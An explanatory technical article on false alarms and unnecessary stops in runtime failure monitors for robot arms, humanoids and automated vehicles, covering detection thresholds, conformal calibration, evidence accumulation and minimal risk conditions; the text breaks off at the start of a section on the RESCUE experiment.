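# False alarms and unnecessary stops in robot fallback systems

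## What a fallback trigger does and what its errors cost

Robots and automated vehicles work reliably only within a range of conditions, which engineers call the machine's envelope. A delivery robot's envelope might include flat floors and indoor light. A driverless car's might include mapped streets but exclude snow. Designers cannot list in advance everything a machine will encounter, so many machines have a monitor, which is software or hardware that tracks the machine as it runs and determines whether to raise an alarm. After an alarm, the machine switches to a fallback, which is a simpler or safer behaviour. This is usually stopping, but it can also be pulling over or asking a person for help.

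A monitor can fail by not triggering when the robot is heading for an accident, or by stopping a robot that was working properly. With a given monitor, designers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The consequences vary enormously. A technician may be able to reset a robot arm in a minute, whereas a driverless car that stops in a tunnel blocks the traffic behind it and risks a collision. The same problem arises with machine guards in factories, automatic emergency brakes, robotaxis and aircraft ground-collision warnings. Signal detection theory, which describes the problem mathematically, dates from the 1950s and also applies to airport baggage screeners.

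### From camera to brakes

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, worked with a simulated aircraft that taxis itself down a runway. (MPC is model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead.) A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its nose points off course, and the normal controller steers by those two estimates. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In one demonstration, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately went wrong, and all 20 aircraft without a runtime monitor ran off the runway.

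The monitor uses a second network, trained on the same clear-morning images to compress and rebuild pictures. This network rebuilds familiar pictures well but strange ones badly, so the monitor uses the size of the rebuilding error as a score for strangeness. At every time step, it compares the score with a threshold. The aircraft steers as usual until the score exceeds the threshold. The fallback then brakes the aircraft to a halt using only its measured speed, which rain does not affect.

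After an alarm, the design has no way of switching back to normal steering. On a working airfield, somebody would have to inspect the aircraft and restart it, and the time this takes is a large part of the disruption a false stop causes.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 recorded runs and tested it on 900 others. With a risk tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have failed. The researchers note that a monitor that always triggered a stop would make the aircraft trivially safe but useless.

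### Misses, false alarms and nuisance stops

A miss occurs when the robot leaves its envelope or starts to fail and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm even though the robot is inside its envelope and would have succeeded. "Nuisance stop" is a broader term for any stop that wasn't needed to prevent harm.

Suppose a delivery robot's training data covers a hospital corridor well, and somebody then hangs a large, bright poster there. The camera images now differ from everything in that data, so the score jumps and the robot halts. This is not a false alarm, because the scene was new, but it is a nuisance stop, because the robot would have passed the poster safely. If the robot had halted in the unchanged corridor because of camera noise, that would have been both a false alarm and a nuisance stop.

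The distinction greatly changes the count for the taxiing aircraft. Sinha and colleagues recorded a false positive only when the error in the camera estimates never exceeded the permitted 7 degrees of heading or 1.3 metres of sideways position. By that definition, the false positive rate was close to zero. Yet up to a fifth of the stopped aircraft would have stayed within the runway's edges, 6 metres from the centre line, without stopping. Most of those stops probably followed real but harmless errors in the camera estimates.

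Other researchers classify these errors differently. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, judges whole runs and counts a monitor as correct on a successful run only if it never raised a warning. The poster and the camera noise then count as the same error. For collision warnings in cars, Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, separate false alarms, which correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, where the algorithm detects a hazard but the driver does not see one. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, points out that a hazard can also disappear after the warning. For example, an alert about a pedestrian may be reasonable when it sounds but become unnecessary when the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb.

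One remedy for the poster problem is to monitor how well the robot performs, not how new its surroundings are. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) computes a bound on how badly the robot should perform in familiar surroundings, then raises an alarm when performance in a new place is worse than that bound. A drone whose steering does not depend on colour or lighting would not trigger the alarm merely by entering a repainted room. However, the robot has to perform badly before the alarm can go off, so the method is unsuitable where the first failure would be the accident it is meant to prevent.

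### Moving the threshold

Scores from normal and troubled tasks overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. For example, glare on a dry runway can produce a higher score than light rain. In the standard model, which Landy sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*, both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, measures how well the score distinguishes trouble from normal running, wherever the threshold is set.

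Take a monitor that detects 95% of troubled tasks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In the standard model its two peaks lie about four standard deviations apart. Suppose that real trouble occurs in 1 task in 1,000, so that 100,000 tasks contain 100 troubled ones. Moving the threshold and changing nothing else gives these results:

| False-alarm rate per task | Trouble detected | False alarms in 100,000 tasks | Misses in 100,000 tasks | Share of alarms that are real |
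|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 4,995 | 1 | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 999 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 100 | 19 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 10 | 40 | 86% |

Plotting the second column against the first gives the monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along the curve. Getting above the curve takes a better score or better sensors, and such improvements have limits. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) acknowledged that radars and detection algorithms had improved, but held that practical constraints make perfect detection hard.

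At the 1% setting, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 troubled tasks but also stops 999 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The same monitor would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of good and bad runs, but about ten out of eleven of its alarms in the field will be false because trouble is rare there. Writers sometimes use "false-alarm rate" for the 1% of normal tasks that are stopped and sometimes for the 91% of alarms that are false, so a buyer can learn very little from a percentage given without a definition.

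The threshold also affects how early an alarm comes, because a gradually rising score reaches a low threshold sooner than a high one. In tests on robot arms, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that thresholds designed to cap false alarms were higher and worked better for detecting failures than for predicting them. Such caps usually come from conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of past successful runs, as in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). Because lateness matters, *ReAP* (2026) grades monitors partly on how far into a failed run the first alarm comes, and treats a miss as an alarm at the end of the run.

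### The cost rule

Which point on the curve is best depends on how often trouble occurs and on what the two errors cost. Let p be the share of cases in which there is real trouble. For any score, the likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable that score is in trouble than in normal running. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by p/(1 − p) gives the odds, after seeing the score, that the trouble is real. Stopping is worthwhile when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false stop. Rearranged, the rule is to stop when

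likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false stop / cost of a miss)

Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the rule by minimising average cost, and Landy derives it by maximising expected gain. In the standard model a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so setting a threshold on the score is equivalent to setting one on the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop. If trouble occurs in 1 case in 1,000, the right-hand side is 999/10,000, or about 0.1, so the robot should stop even on a score that is ten times as typical of normal running as of trouble. If trouble occurs in 1 case in 1,000,000, the right-hand side is about 100, so the robot should stop only if the score is at least a hundred times as typical of trouble as of normal running.

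In the first case, the best threshold for the monitor in the table gives a false-alarm rate of about 8% per task and detects 99.5% of trouble. In the second, the best threshold gives a rate of about 0.08% and detects only 80%. Trouble is rarer in the second case, but the machine and the consequences of each kind of error are the same. When trouble is that rare, even a designer who believes a miss is catastrophic should accept missing one in five, because catching those too would take too many unnecessary stops.

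People find this hard to accept and to do. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, who has reason to search bags readily because missing a bomb would be horrific, but also reason to hold back because bombs are rare. In experiments with lopsided odds or payoffs, people typically shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. An engineer who picks a threshold by feel could well make the same mistake.

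The numbers that go into the rule are also uncertain. A developer who has watched 10,000 runs cannot tell whether trouble occurs in 1 run in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, yet the required ratio differs tenfold between them. The cost ratio involves a judgement about injuries and lost work, and the people who are injured may not be the people who lose work. The simple rule also assumes that a stop prevents the harm. Nowak's fuller version subtracts the cost that remains after a correct alarm, so the benefit of stopping shrinks towards zero as the alarm comes later. The false-alarm rate at which a monitor breaks even therefore depends on the response and its cost. *RESCUE* (2026) works out this rate for robot arms.

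### Ten checks a second

A monitor usually makes many decisions per task. Suppose it checks the robot ten times a second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check. If the checks are independent, the monitor will average 36 false alarms over the 36,000 checks in an hour, and a one-minute task will have a 45% chance of at least one.

In practice, consecutive checks are correlated. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, and low sun or a wet floor can keep the score high for seconds. The correlation leaves the average at 36 alarmed checks an hour but bunches them. If each patch of glare sets off 12 alarmed checks in a row, the robot has three interruptions an hour. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports another cause of bunching in driving monitors. Each check looks three seconds ahead, so consecutive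 checks cover much of the same stretch of road, and one false-alarm situation produces several alarms.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) measured the effect with alarms meant to predict when drivers would take back control from driving automation. At one setting, false alarms occurred in 5.3% of short intervals and in 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them. If the intervals were independent, two would be enough to bring the window figure to 10%, and the windows held more than two. This setting caught 57% of takeovers. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 2.3% of windows but caught 33% of takeovers. None of these false-alarm figures is a rate per hour of driving, which is what a passenger would want to know.

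Counting separate events per minute comes closer to that. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that its monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving planner it watched, with one false-alarm event every two minutes. It detected 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The planners tested were poor drivers, entering a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. A competent car would have far fewer collision episodes, so false alarms at the same rate would far outnumber real ones.

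A common defence against false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that stops the robot only after the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames, so one noisy frame cannot trigger a stop. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would happen about once in 28,000 hours. The real gain is far smaller because some causes of false alarms persist across frames. Glare that lasts two seconds, for example, would still stop the robot.

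Waiting for the third frame also delays the fallback by 0.2 seconds at ten checks a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in that time. If a real danger shows up in only two frames before something blocks the camera's view, the fallback never triggers.

### Counting lost time

Availability is the share of intended working time in which the robot can work. If stops are the only interruption, it equals the running time between stops divided by the sum of that time and the recovery time. A robot that stops falsely once every two hours of running and takes ten minutes to recover has an availability of 120/130, or 92%. It is idle for about 37 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

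Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. Halving the number of false stops raises this robot's availability to 96%, and so does cutting the recovery time to five minutes. A faster restart procedure can therefore improve availability as much as a better monitor, and it is often easier to build. With the monitor that raises 36 independent false alarms an hour, the robot runs for an average of 100 seconds between stops. If each recovery takes ten minutes, its availability is 14%.

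In a fleet of a hundred robots with 92% availability, about eight are stopped at any moment, but only if someone is free to restart each one promptly. Driverless cars often depend on remote staff who respond to a vehicle's requests for help, and many simultaneous stops can overload them. Availability also gives every idle minute the same weight, wherever the machine has stopped.

### When stopping is the hazard

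The standard term for an automated vehicle's safe end state is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within set limits and needs no human standing by, must be able to reach that condition unaided. It may leave the traffic lanes before stopping, return to its depot, or stop in its current path.

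The two simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* are the straight stop and the in-lane stop, both of which halt the vehicle in its path. Whether they are good enough depends on where the vehicle is. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* suggests that an immediate halt may be right for a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front sensor, while a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may do better to drive to the hard shoulder. A car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle, and its passengers have nowhere safe to go.

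A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that the SAE definition is too lenient. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the system can manage in the circumstances, every system that can stop at all achieves it. The post distinguishes the attainable condition, which is the best the automated driver can do in its present state, from the expected condition, which is what a working automated driver could do with that vehicle on that road. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may be all the system can attain, but the car could physically have reached the shoulder, so the automated driver has failed to meet the expected condition. The post acknowledges that the boundary between driver and vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could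 belong to either.

The proposal sets a strict standard for false alarms. Nothing on the car is broken in a false alarm, so stopping in a live lane falls short of the expected condition if there is a usable shoulder.

International rules leave this point open. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its drafting papers, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, use the term "mitigated" risk condition. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* accepts a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot as a possible end state. In April 2026, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) noted that the text did not require manufacturers to report a completed stop in an unsafe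 location and did not define such a location. On that reading, a car that stops in a live lane for no reason has reached its safe state, and its manufacturer has no fallback failure to report.

Some robots have no safe way to stop suddenly. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs in mid-stride falls over. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) therefore uses a balancing routine as the fallback, and switches to it when the monitor predicts a fall or when the prediction is too uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes, and it predicted every eventual fall. Under the hardest disturbances, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction. Waiting an extra 0.2 seconds for three alarms in a row would use up about a third of that time. Stopping a robot arm can also be dangerous, because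 it may drop its load if it loses power, or leave a heavy part hanging over somebody's hands if it freezes.

The cost rule requires stronger evidence for a stop where stopping is more dangerous, so a single threshold for every location will be wrong in most of them. Suppose that trouble occurs in 1 case in 1,000 and that a false stop in a live lane is a hundred times as bad as one in a car park. A miss is then only 100 times as bad as a false stop in the live lane, and the required likelihood ratio rises from 0.1 to 10. For the monitor in the table, the best false-alarm rate falls from 8% to 0.5% per task, and the share of trouble missed rises from 0.5% to 8%.

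Designers can also make the stop less dangerous. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road, with landing as its fallback. A planner that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed came down in the road. Their controller always kept a safe landing area within reach. It slowed the drone on the near side and crossed only when it had found a path from which the drone could land beyond the road. This precaution makes every trip somewhat slower, but it means that a false alarm over the road leads to a safe landing instead of a crash.

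## Failure detectors for robot arms tuned to a false-alarm target

Many robot arms now run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Engineers usually train it on human demonstrations of the task. These policies can fail in too many ways to list. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recorded one policy's attempts to place a square part on a peg. In some runs the gripper never picked up the part. In others it dropped the part early or late, or left it tilted on the peg.

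Collecting examples of every failure would take too long and could damage the robot, so many researchers build the monitor from successful runs alone. Those runs show how high the monitor's score goes when nothing is wrong, so a designer can use them to set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

### Ranking the successful runs

The standard method is conformal calibration. The designer runs the robot until it has completed the task n times, and notes the highest score that the monitor gave in each run. The designer then chooses a target false-alarm rate d per run, sorts the n highest scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score whose rank is

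⌈(n + 1)(1 − d)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a 5% target, (n + 1)(1 − d) is 51 × 0.95, or 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th score, the second highest.

If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to land in any of 51 positions: below all 50 old scores, between any two neighbours, or above them all. It sets off an alarm only in the top two positions, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. A threshold at the 48th score would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the target. The calculation holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the old and new runs come from the same conditions, so that any ordering of them is equally likely.

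With ten runs and a 5% target, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th-lowest score, which does not exist, so no finite threshold meets the target. Even a threshold at the highest of the ten scores leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm, about 9%. A 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% target requires at least 99. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from 50 runs for each simulated task, but from only ten runs for a real robot. A percentile of ten scores cannot be higher than the highest of them, so the expected false-alarm rate on the real robot was at least 9%.

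Taking one score per run matters. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, instead set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from individual time steps. Their monitor for OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, scored a step from shortly before a failure higher than a step from elsewhere in a failed run 97% of the time. Yet with normal camera images it gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run. Some of those warnings may have been right, because the policy failed in 43% of these runs, but a robot that stopped at every warning would stop about three times per task.

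Even with a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, an arm that repeats a one-minute task all day would stop unnecessarily about three times an hour.

### Thresholds that change during the task

A single threshold suits a score that can only rise, such as STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced. The policies it monitors plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each time, STAC samples many possible plans and measures how much their distribution has shifted over the overlapping movements. A policy that wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high value. STAC adds up these values over the run, so the final total is always the highest.

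The drawback is that failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, and a longer run has a larger total. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* concludes that cumulative scores recognise failures mainly by their length. In the simulated tests of Xu and colleagues, STAC nearly always raised its alarm after an average successful run would have finished. By then a simple time limit would have raised the alarm too. STAC also needed 1.45 seconds of computing per time step because it sampled 256 plans, while the best of Xu and colleagues' own scores needed about 0.04 seconds.

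Xu and colleagues therefore used scores that can fall as well as rise, with a threshold that changes over time, in their framework FAIL-Detect. Its most consistent score measures how improbable the current camera view and joint positions would be in a successful run. Even in a successful run, this score may be higher while the gripper closes on an object than while the arm moves through empty space, so a fixed threshold would either cause false alarms during the grasp or miss failures at other times.

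*ReAP* sets out one way to build such a band:

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups, with about 30% in the first.
2. From the first group, compute the average score and the spread of scores at each moment of the task.
3. For each run in the second group, measure how far the score rises above the average at each moment, divide by the spread, and keep the largest result.
4. Find the value q that only the target share of those results exceeds. The threshold at each moment is the average plus q times the spread.

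Each run in the second group still contributes a single number, so the ranking argument can still apply, but only the second group counts towards n. Of 20 successful runs, 14 are left for the ranking, which is too few for a target below 1 in 15, or 6.7%.

Taking the 95th percentile separately at each moment is simpler, but the small chances of a false alarm at each check add up over a run, as they do with Mahato and Ren's per-step threshold. In *ReAP*'s comparison on the OpenVLA policy, the simpler method moved the average first alarm from 45% to 15% of the way through a failed run. It also lowered balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, from 74% to 62%.

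Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some of the simulated runs, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through. With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A monitor can reach a balanced accuracy of 75% by detecting 75% of failures and stopping 25% of good runs, or by detecting 55% of failures and stopping 5% of good runs.

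### Requiring both alarms, or either

Many monitors combine two scores because different failures show up in different signals. STAC misses a robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place, because the robot's plans stay consistent. Agia and colleagues therefore combined STAC with a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, and named the combination Sentinel. The vision-language model receives video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took 14 seconds on average to answer. They considered this acceptable because a robot that is only failing to make progress doesn't need to be stopped urgently. On tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone detected 44% of them and Sentinel detected 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

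Sentinel stops the robot when either of its two alarms goes off. This detects at least as many failures as the better alarm alone, but the false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two alarms' rates. Two alarms at 5% each can produce a combined rate of up to 10%. To guarantee 5% overall, the designer has to calibrate each alarm to 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successful runs instead of 19.

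A "both" rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores do, has a false-alarm rate no higher than the lower of the two scores' rates. If the false alarms were independent, two 5% rates would combine to 0.25%. But the monitor misses every failure that only one score detects.

FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses the "both" rule. It sums two scores over a short sliding window and raises an alarm only while both sums are above their thresholds. The first score measures how unfamiliar the scene is, using a network trained to copy the output of a fixed network on images from successful runs. It copies badly on images unlike those. The second score measures how scattered the policy's sampled movements are. The reasoning is that a policy can cope with some unfamiliar scenes, and its sampled movements can scatter briefly in a successful run,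 but the two together usually indicate a problem. The tests covered sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair with real robots.

*ReAP* takes the opposite approach. It computes one score from the current camera image and another from a forecast of the result of the robot's next planned movements. Either score can raise the alarm. Unlike the other monitors here, it learns its scores from both failed and successful runs, although it sets its thresholds from successful runs alone. The counts below come from ten simulated household tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it, under two policies.

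| Monitor and test | Alarm rule | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box | One score | 99% | 6% |
| Sentinel, closing a box | Either | 100% | 13% |
| Sentinel, pushing a real chair | Either | 100% | 10% |
| FIPER, five tasks | Both | 72% | 16% |
| FIPER's scores, five tasks | Either | 98% | 82% |
| ReAP, OpenVLA policy | Either | 83% | 28% |
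| ReAP's scores, OpenVLA policy | Both | 55% | 8% |
| ReAP, π0 policy | Either | 85% | 3% |
| ReAP's scores, π0 policy | Both | 63% | 1% |

The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the tasks and targets differ. The target was 5% for STAC, an average over values from 1% to 10% for FIPER, and 15% for each of ReAP's two alarms. The chair test had only ten successful runs, so its 10% false-alarm rate reflects a single false alarm. Only the two rules applied to the same scores can be compared fairly.

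For the OpenVLA policy, switching from the "both" rule to the "either" rule caught 21 more of the 75 failures and stopped 15 more of the 75 successes. If the policy failed in 1 run in 100 instead of half of them, and the monitor's rates stayed the same, each extra failure caught would come with about 70 extra false stops. For the π0 policy, the same switch caught 13 more failures and added only two false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* recommends the "either" rule where a failure could injure somebody or break something expensive, which fits the cost rule.

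### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits the rate of false alarms in successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet a 5% false-alarm target but detect only about 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failed runs.

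Some widely used safety checks are nearly random in this sense. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared several signals on three simulated policies. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, policies that also take instructions in words.) Gupta describes counting movements that were too fast as the most common safety check in the software that runs such policies, but it predicted failure no better than chance for two of the three. Counting how often the commands reversed direction predicted failure well for all three. A designer could calibrate either signal to the same false-alarm target, so meeting the target doesn't show that a signal is useful for predicting failure.

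The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, even if the change is harmless. In the box-closing test, Agia and colleagues included monitors that measured how different the scene looked from the calibration runs. With familiar boxes, these monitors raised no alarm in at least 95% of successful runs. When the researchers changed the boxes' sizes and proportions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but these monitors raised an alarm in all of those successful runs, which in use would have caused a nuisance stop each time.

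Xu and colleagues saw the same thing with their real robot. When the towel started out crumpled or was an unfamiliar colour, some monitors calibrated on the usual conditions flagged every run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions generally helped, but someone would have to collect those runs at every new site. The researchers also suggest that some of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

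FIPER's thresholds came with a proof that at most 1% to 10% of familiar successful runs would set off an alarm, yet 16% of successful runs did. Altered objects and positions in the tests explain at least part of the gap. The researchers may also have widened it by using the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold, while the proof requires separate sets. A network copies best on the images it trained on, so those runs are likely to score too low, which would make the threshold too low as well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges the requirement but reports that reusing the runs worked well in practice.

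Even when conditions stay the same, the target holds only on average over the calibration sets a designer might have collected. For example, setting the threshold at the 49th of 50 scores gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3.9%. If many teams each collected their own 50 runs, about 28% of them would get a monitor with a true rate above 5%, and about 3% would get one with a true rate above 10%. A team cannot tell from its 50 runs whether it is one of them. To reduce that risk, it would have to collect more runs or aim for a lower rate than it needs.

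The designer still has to choose the false-alarm target. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* notes that there is generally no best value and averages its results over ten values. *ReAP* averages its main results over targets from 5% to 25%. Averaging is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but a factory has to pick one target, and to do that it must estimate what a stop costs. ReAP's trials on a real robot could not provide that estimate because the researchers recorded the alarms and let the robot continue.

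### Accumulating evidence

The thresholds so far mostly apply to a score from one moment or a short window. A different approach is to let weak evidence build up, as STAC does, but also to let it drain away. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method of this kind from 1954, and Gupta includes a version in a monitoring toolkit for robot policies. At each step the monitor works out p, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as extreme as the current one. It then updates a running total S:

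S(new) = max(0, S(old) + 1 − α) if p is below α, and max(0, S(old) − α) otherwise

With α at 5%, an unusual step adds 0.95 to the total and an ordinary step subtracts 0.05. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. One odd camera frame has no lasting effect because 19 ordinary steps cancel it.

This delays detection. If h is 3, an alarm requires at least four unusual steps, or 0.4 seconds at ten checks a second. A milder fault that makes one step in five unusual takes about two seconds to reach the limit.

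False alarms still occur. In normal running, 5% of steps are unusual by definition, so the additions and subtractions balance on average and the total drifts at random. If the steps are independent, it passes 3 about once every 240 steps, or every 24 seconds. Doubling the threshold h makes that interval nearly four times as long but roughly doubles the detection delay. Designers can also subtract slightly more than α at each ordinary step, which makes false alarms much rarer but slows the response to mild faults.

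In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) accumulate evidence in a way that limits false alarms without calibration runs. Their monitor checks a barrier certificate, a learned function that assigns a danger level to every state of the robot. The level is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the certificate is valid, the level does not rise on average from one step to the next.

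The monitor tests this by placing imaginary bets, starting with a stake of 1 and betting at each step that the danger level will rise. A change of δ in the level multiplies the stake by 1 + λδ, where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set beforehand. The monitor bets more after a steady rise and nothing after a recent fall. If the certificate is valid, these bets cannot increase the stake on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm in any one run is therefore at most 5%, however long the run lasts. This property is called "anytime-valid".

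In simulations with a valid certificate and a 5% limit, the false-alarm rate from the worst starting state was 0.9%. The limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, the designer could lower the limit to 0.05% per run, but the monitor would then not react until the stake reached 2,000.

Cao and colleagues tested how delaying alarms affects a robot arm's safety in three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced faults such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and the arm locked its brakes at an alarm. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46%). With the monitor, it left in 22% of faulty runs when the limit on the stake stayed at 10, 36% when the limit fell from about 550 to 10 by the end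 of the run to avoid early false alarms, and 11% when the limit rose from about 3.7 to 10.

The last setting raises the guaranteed maximum chance of a false alarm from 10% to 27% per run, although no fault-free run set off an alarm. It also missed the fastest failures, including runs in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. A monitor that accumulates evidence therefore also needs a faster check for sudden faults.

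A valid alarm from this monitor can still cause a nuisance stop, because the alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of harm. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region, with or without a stop.

### Cautious estimates of position

Some false alarms occur because monitors are designed to allow for uncertainty about the robot's position. Suppose an arm must keep its tool out of a forbidden region, and the monitor calculates the tool's position from sensors in the joints. At a reach of 80 centimetres, an error of one degree in the measured shoulder angle shifts the calculated position by 14 millimetres. A monitor that ignored such errors could miss a real intrusion. A conservative monitor tracks every position the tool could be in, given the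 readings and their possible error, and raises an alarm if any of them lies in the forbidden region.

In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues studied a monitor of this kind on a simulated five-joint arm. The monitor represents the possible joint angles as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with a centre and a list of directions in which the true state might differ from it, each up to a fixed distance. As long as the sensor errors stay within their assumed limits, the true state is always inside the shape, so the monitor never misses an intrusion. It guarantees no limit on false alarms, whereas conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses.

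The shape causes more false alarms than the sensors alone would. Each new measurement adds directions to the list, and a small computer soon runs out of memory or time, so the monitor must regularly replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. The simpler shape includes positions that the readings had ruled out. If this increases the shoulder's possible error from 1 degree to 1.5, the tool sets off an alarm 21 millimetres from the forbidden region instead of 14. The excess carries over into later steps, and further simplifications can add to it.

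The simplification method that enlarges the shape least depends on the current shape and on the measurements that follow. Earlier monitors used one method throughout. Krsmanović and colleagues had the monitor compare sequences of methods over up to five future measurements and apply the first method in the best sequence. Because this search was too slow for a small computer, they trained small neural networks to imitate its choices. A wrong choice by a network can only make the shape larger than necessary, since every available method produces a shape that contains all the possible positions.

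On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, switching between methods produced a significantly lower false-alarm rate than using any one method throughout, and it kept the guarantee against misses. Moving a threshold could not have done both. Some false alarms remain even with a perfect choice of method, because sensor readings are uncertain. Reducing those requires more accurate joint sensors or a layout that keeps the arm's work further from the forbidden region.

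## An experiment on whether acting on robot alarms pays

Most tests of robot-arm detectors record the alarms and let the robot carry on. They measure how often the alarms are right, but not whether acting on them would have helped. *RESCUE*, an October 2026 paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, addresses whether acting on them helps. In one example, a simulated arm grips a block loosely and drops it somewhere hard to reach. If nobody intervenes, the arm keeps trying until its time runs out. A reset has drawbacks, but it gets the task finished sooner. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how much time the reset saves, how serious its drawbacks are, and how many good runs the monitor interrupts.

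### Replaying the same moment

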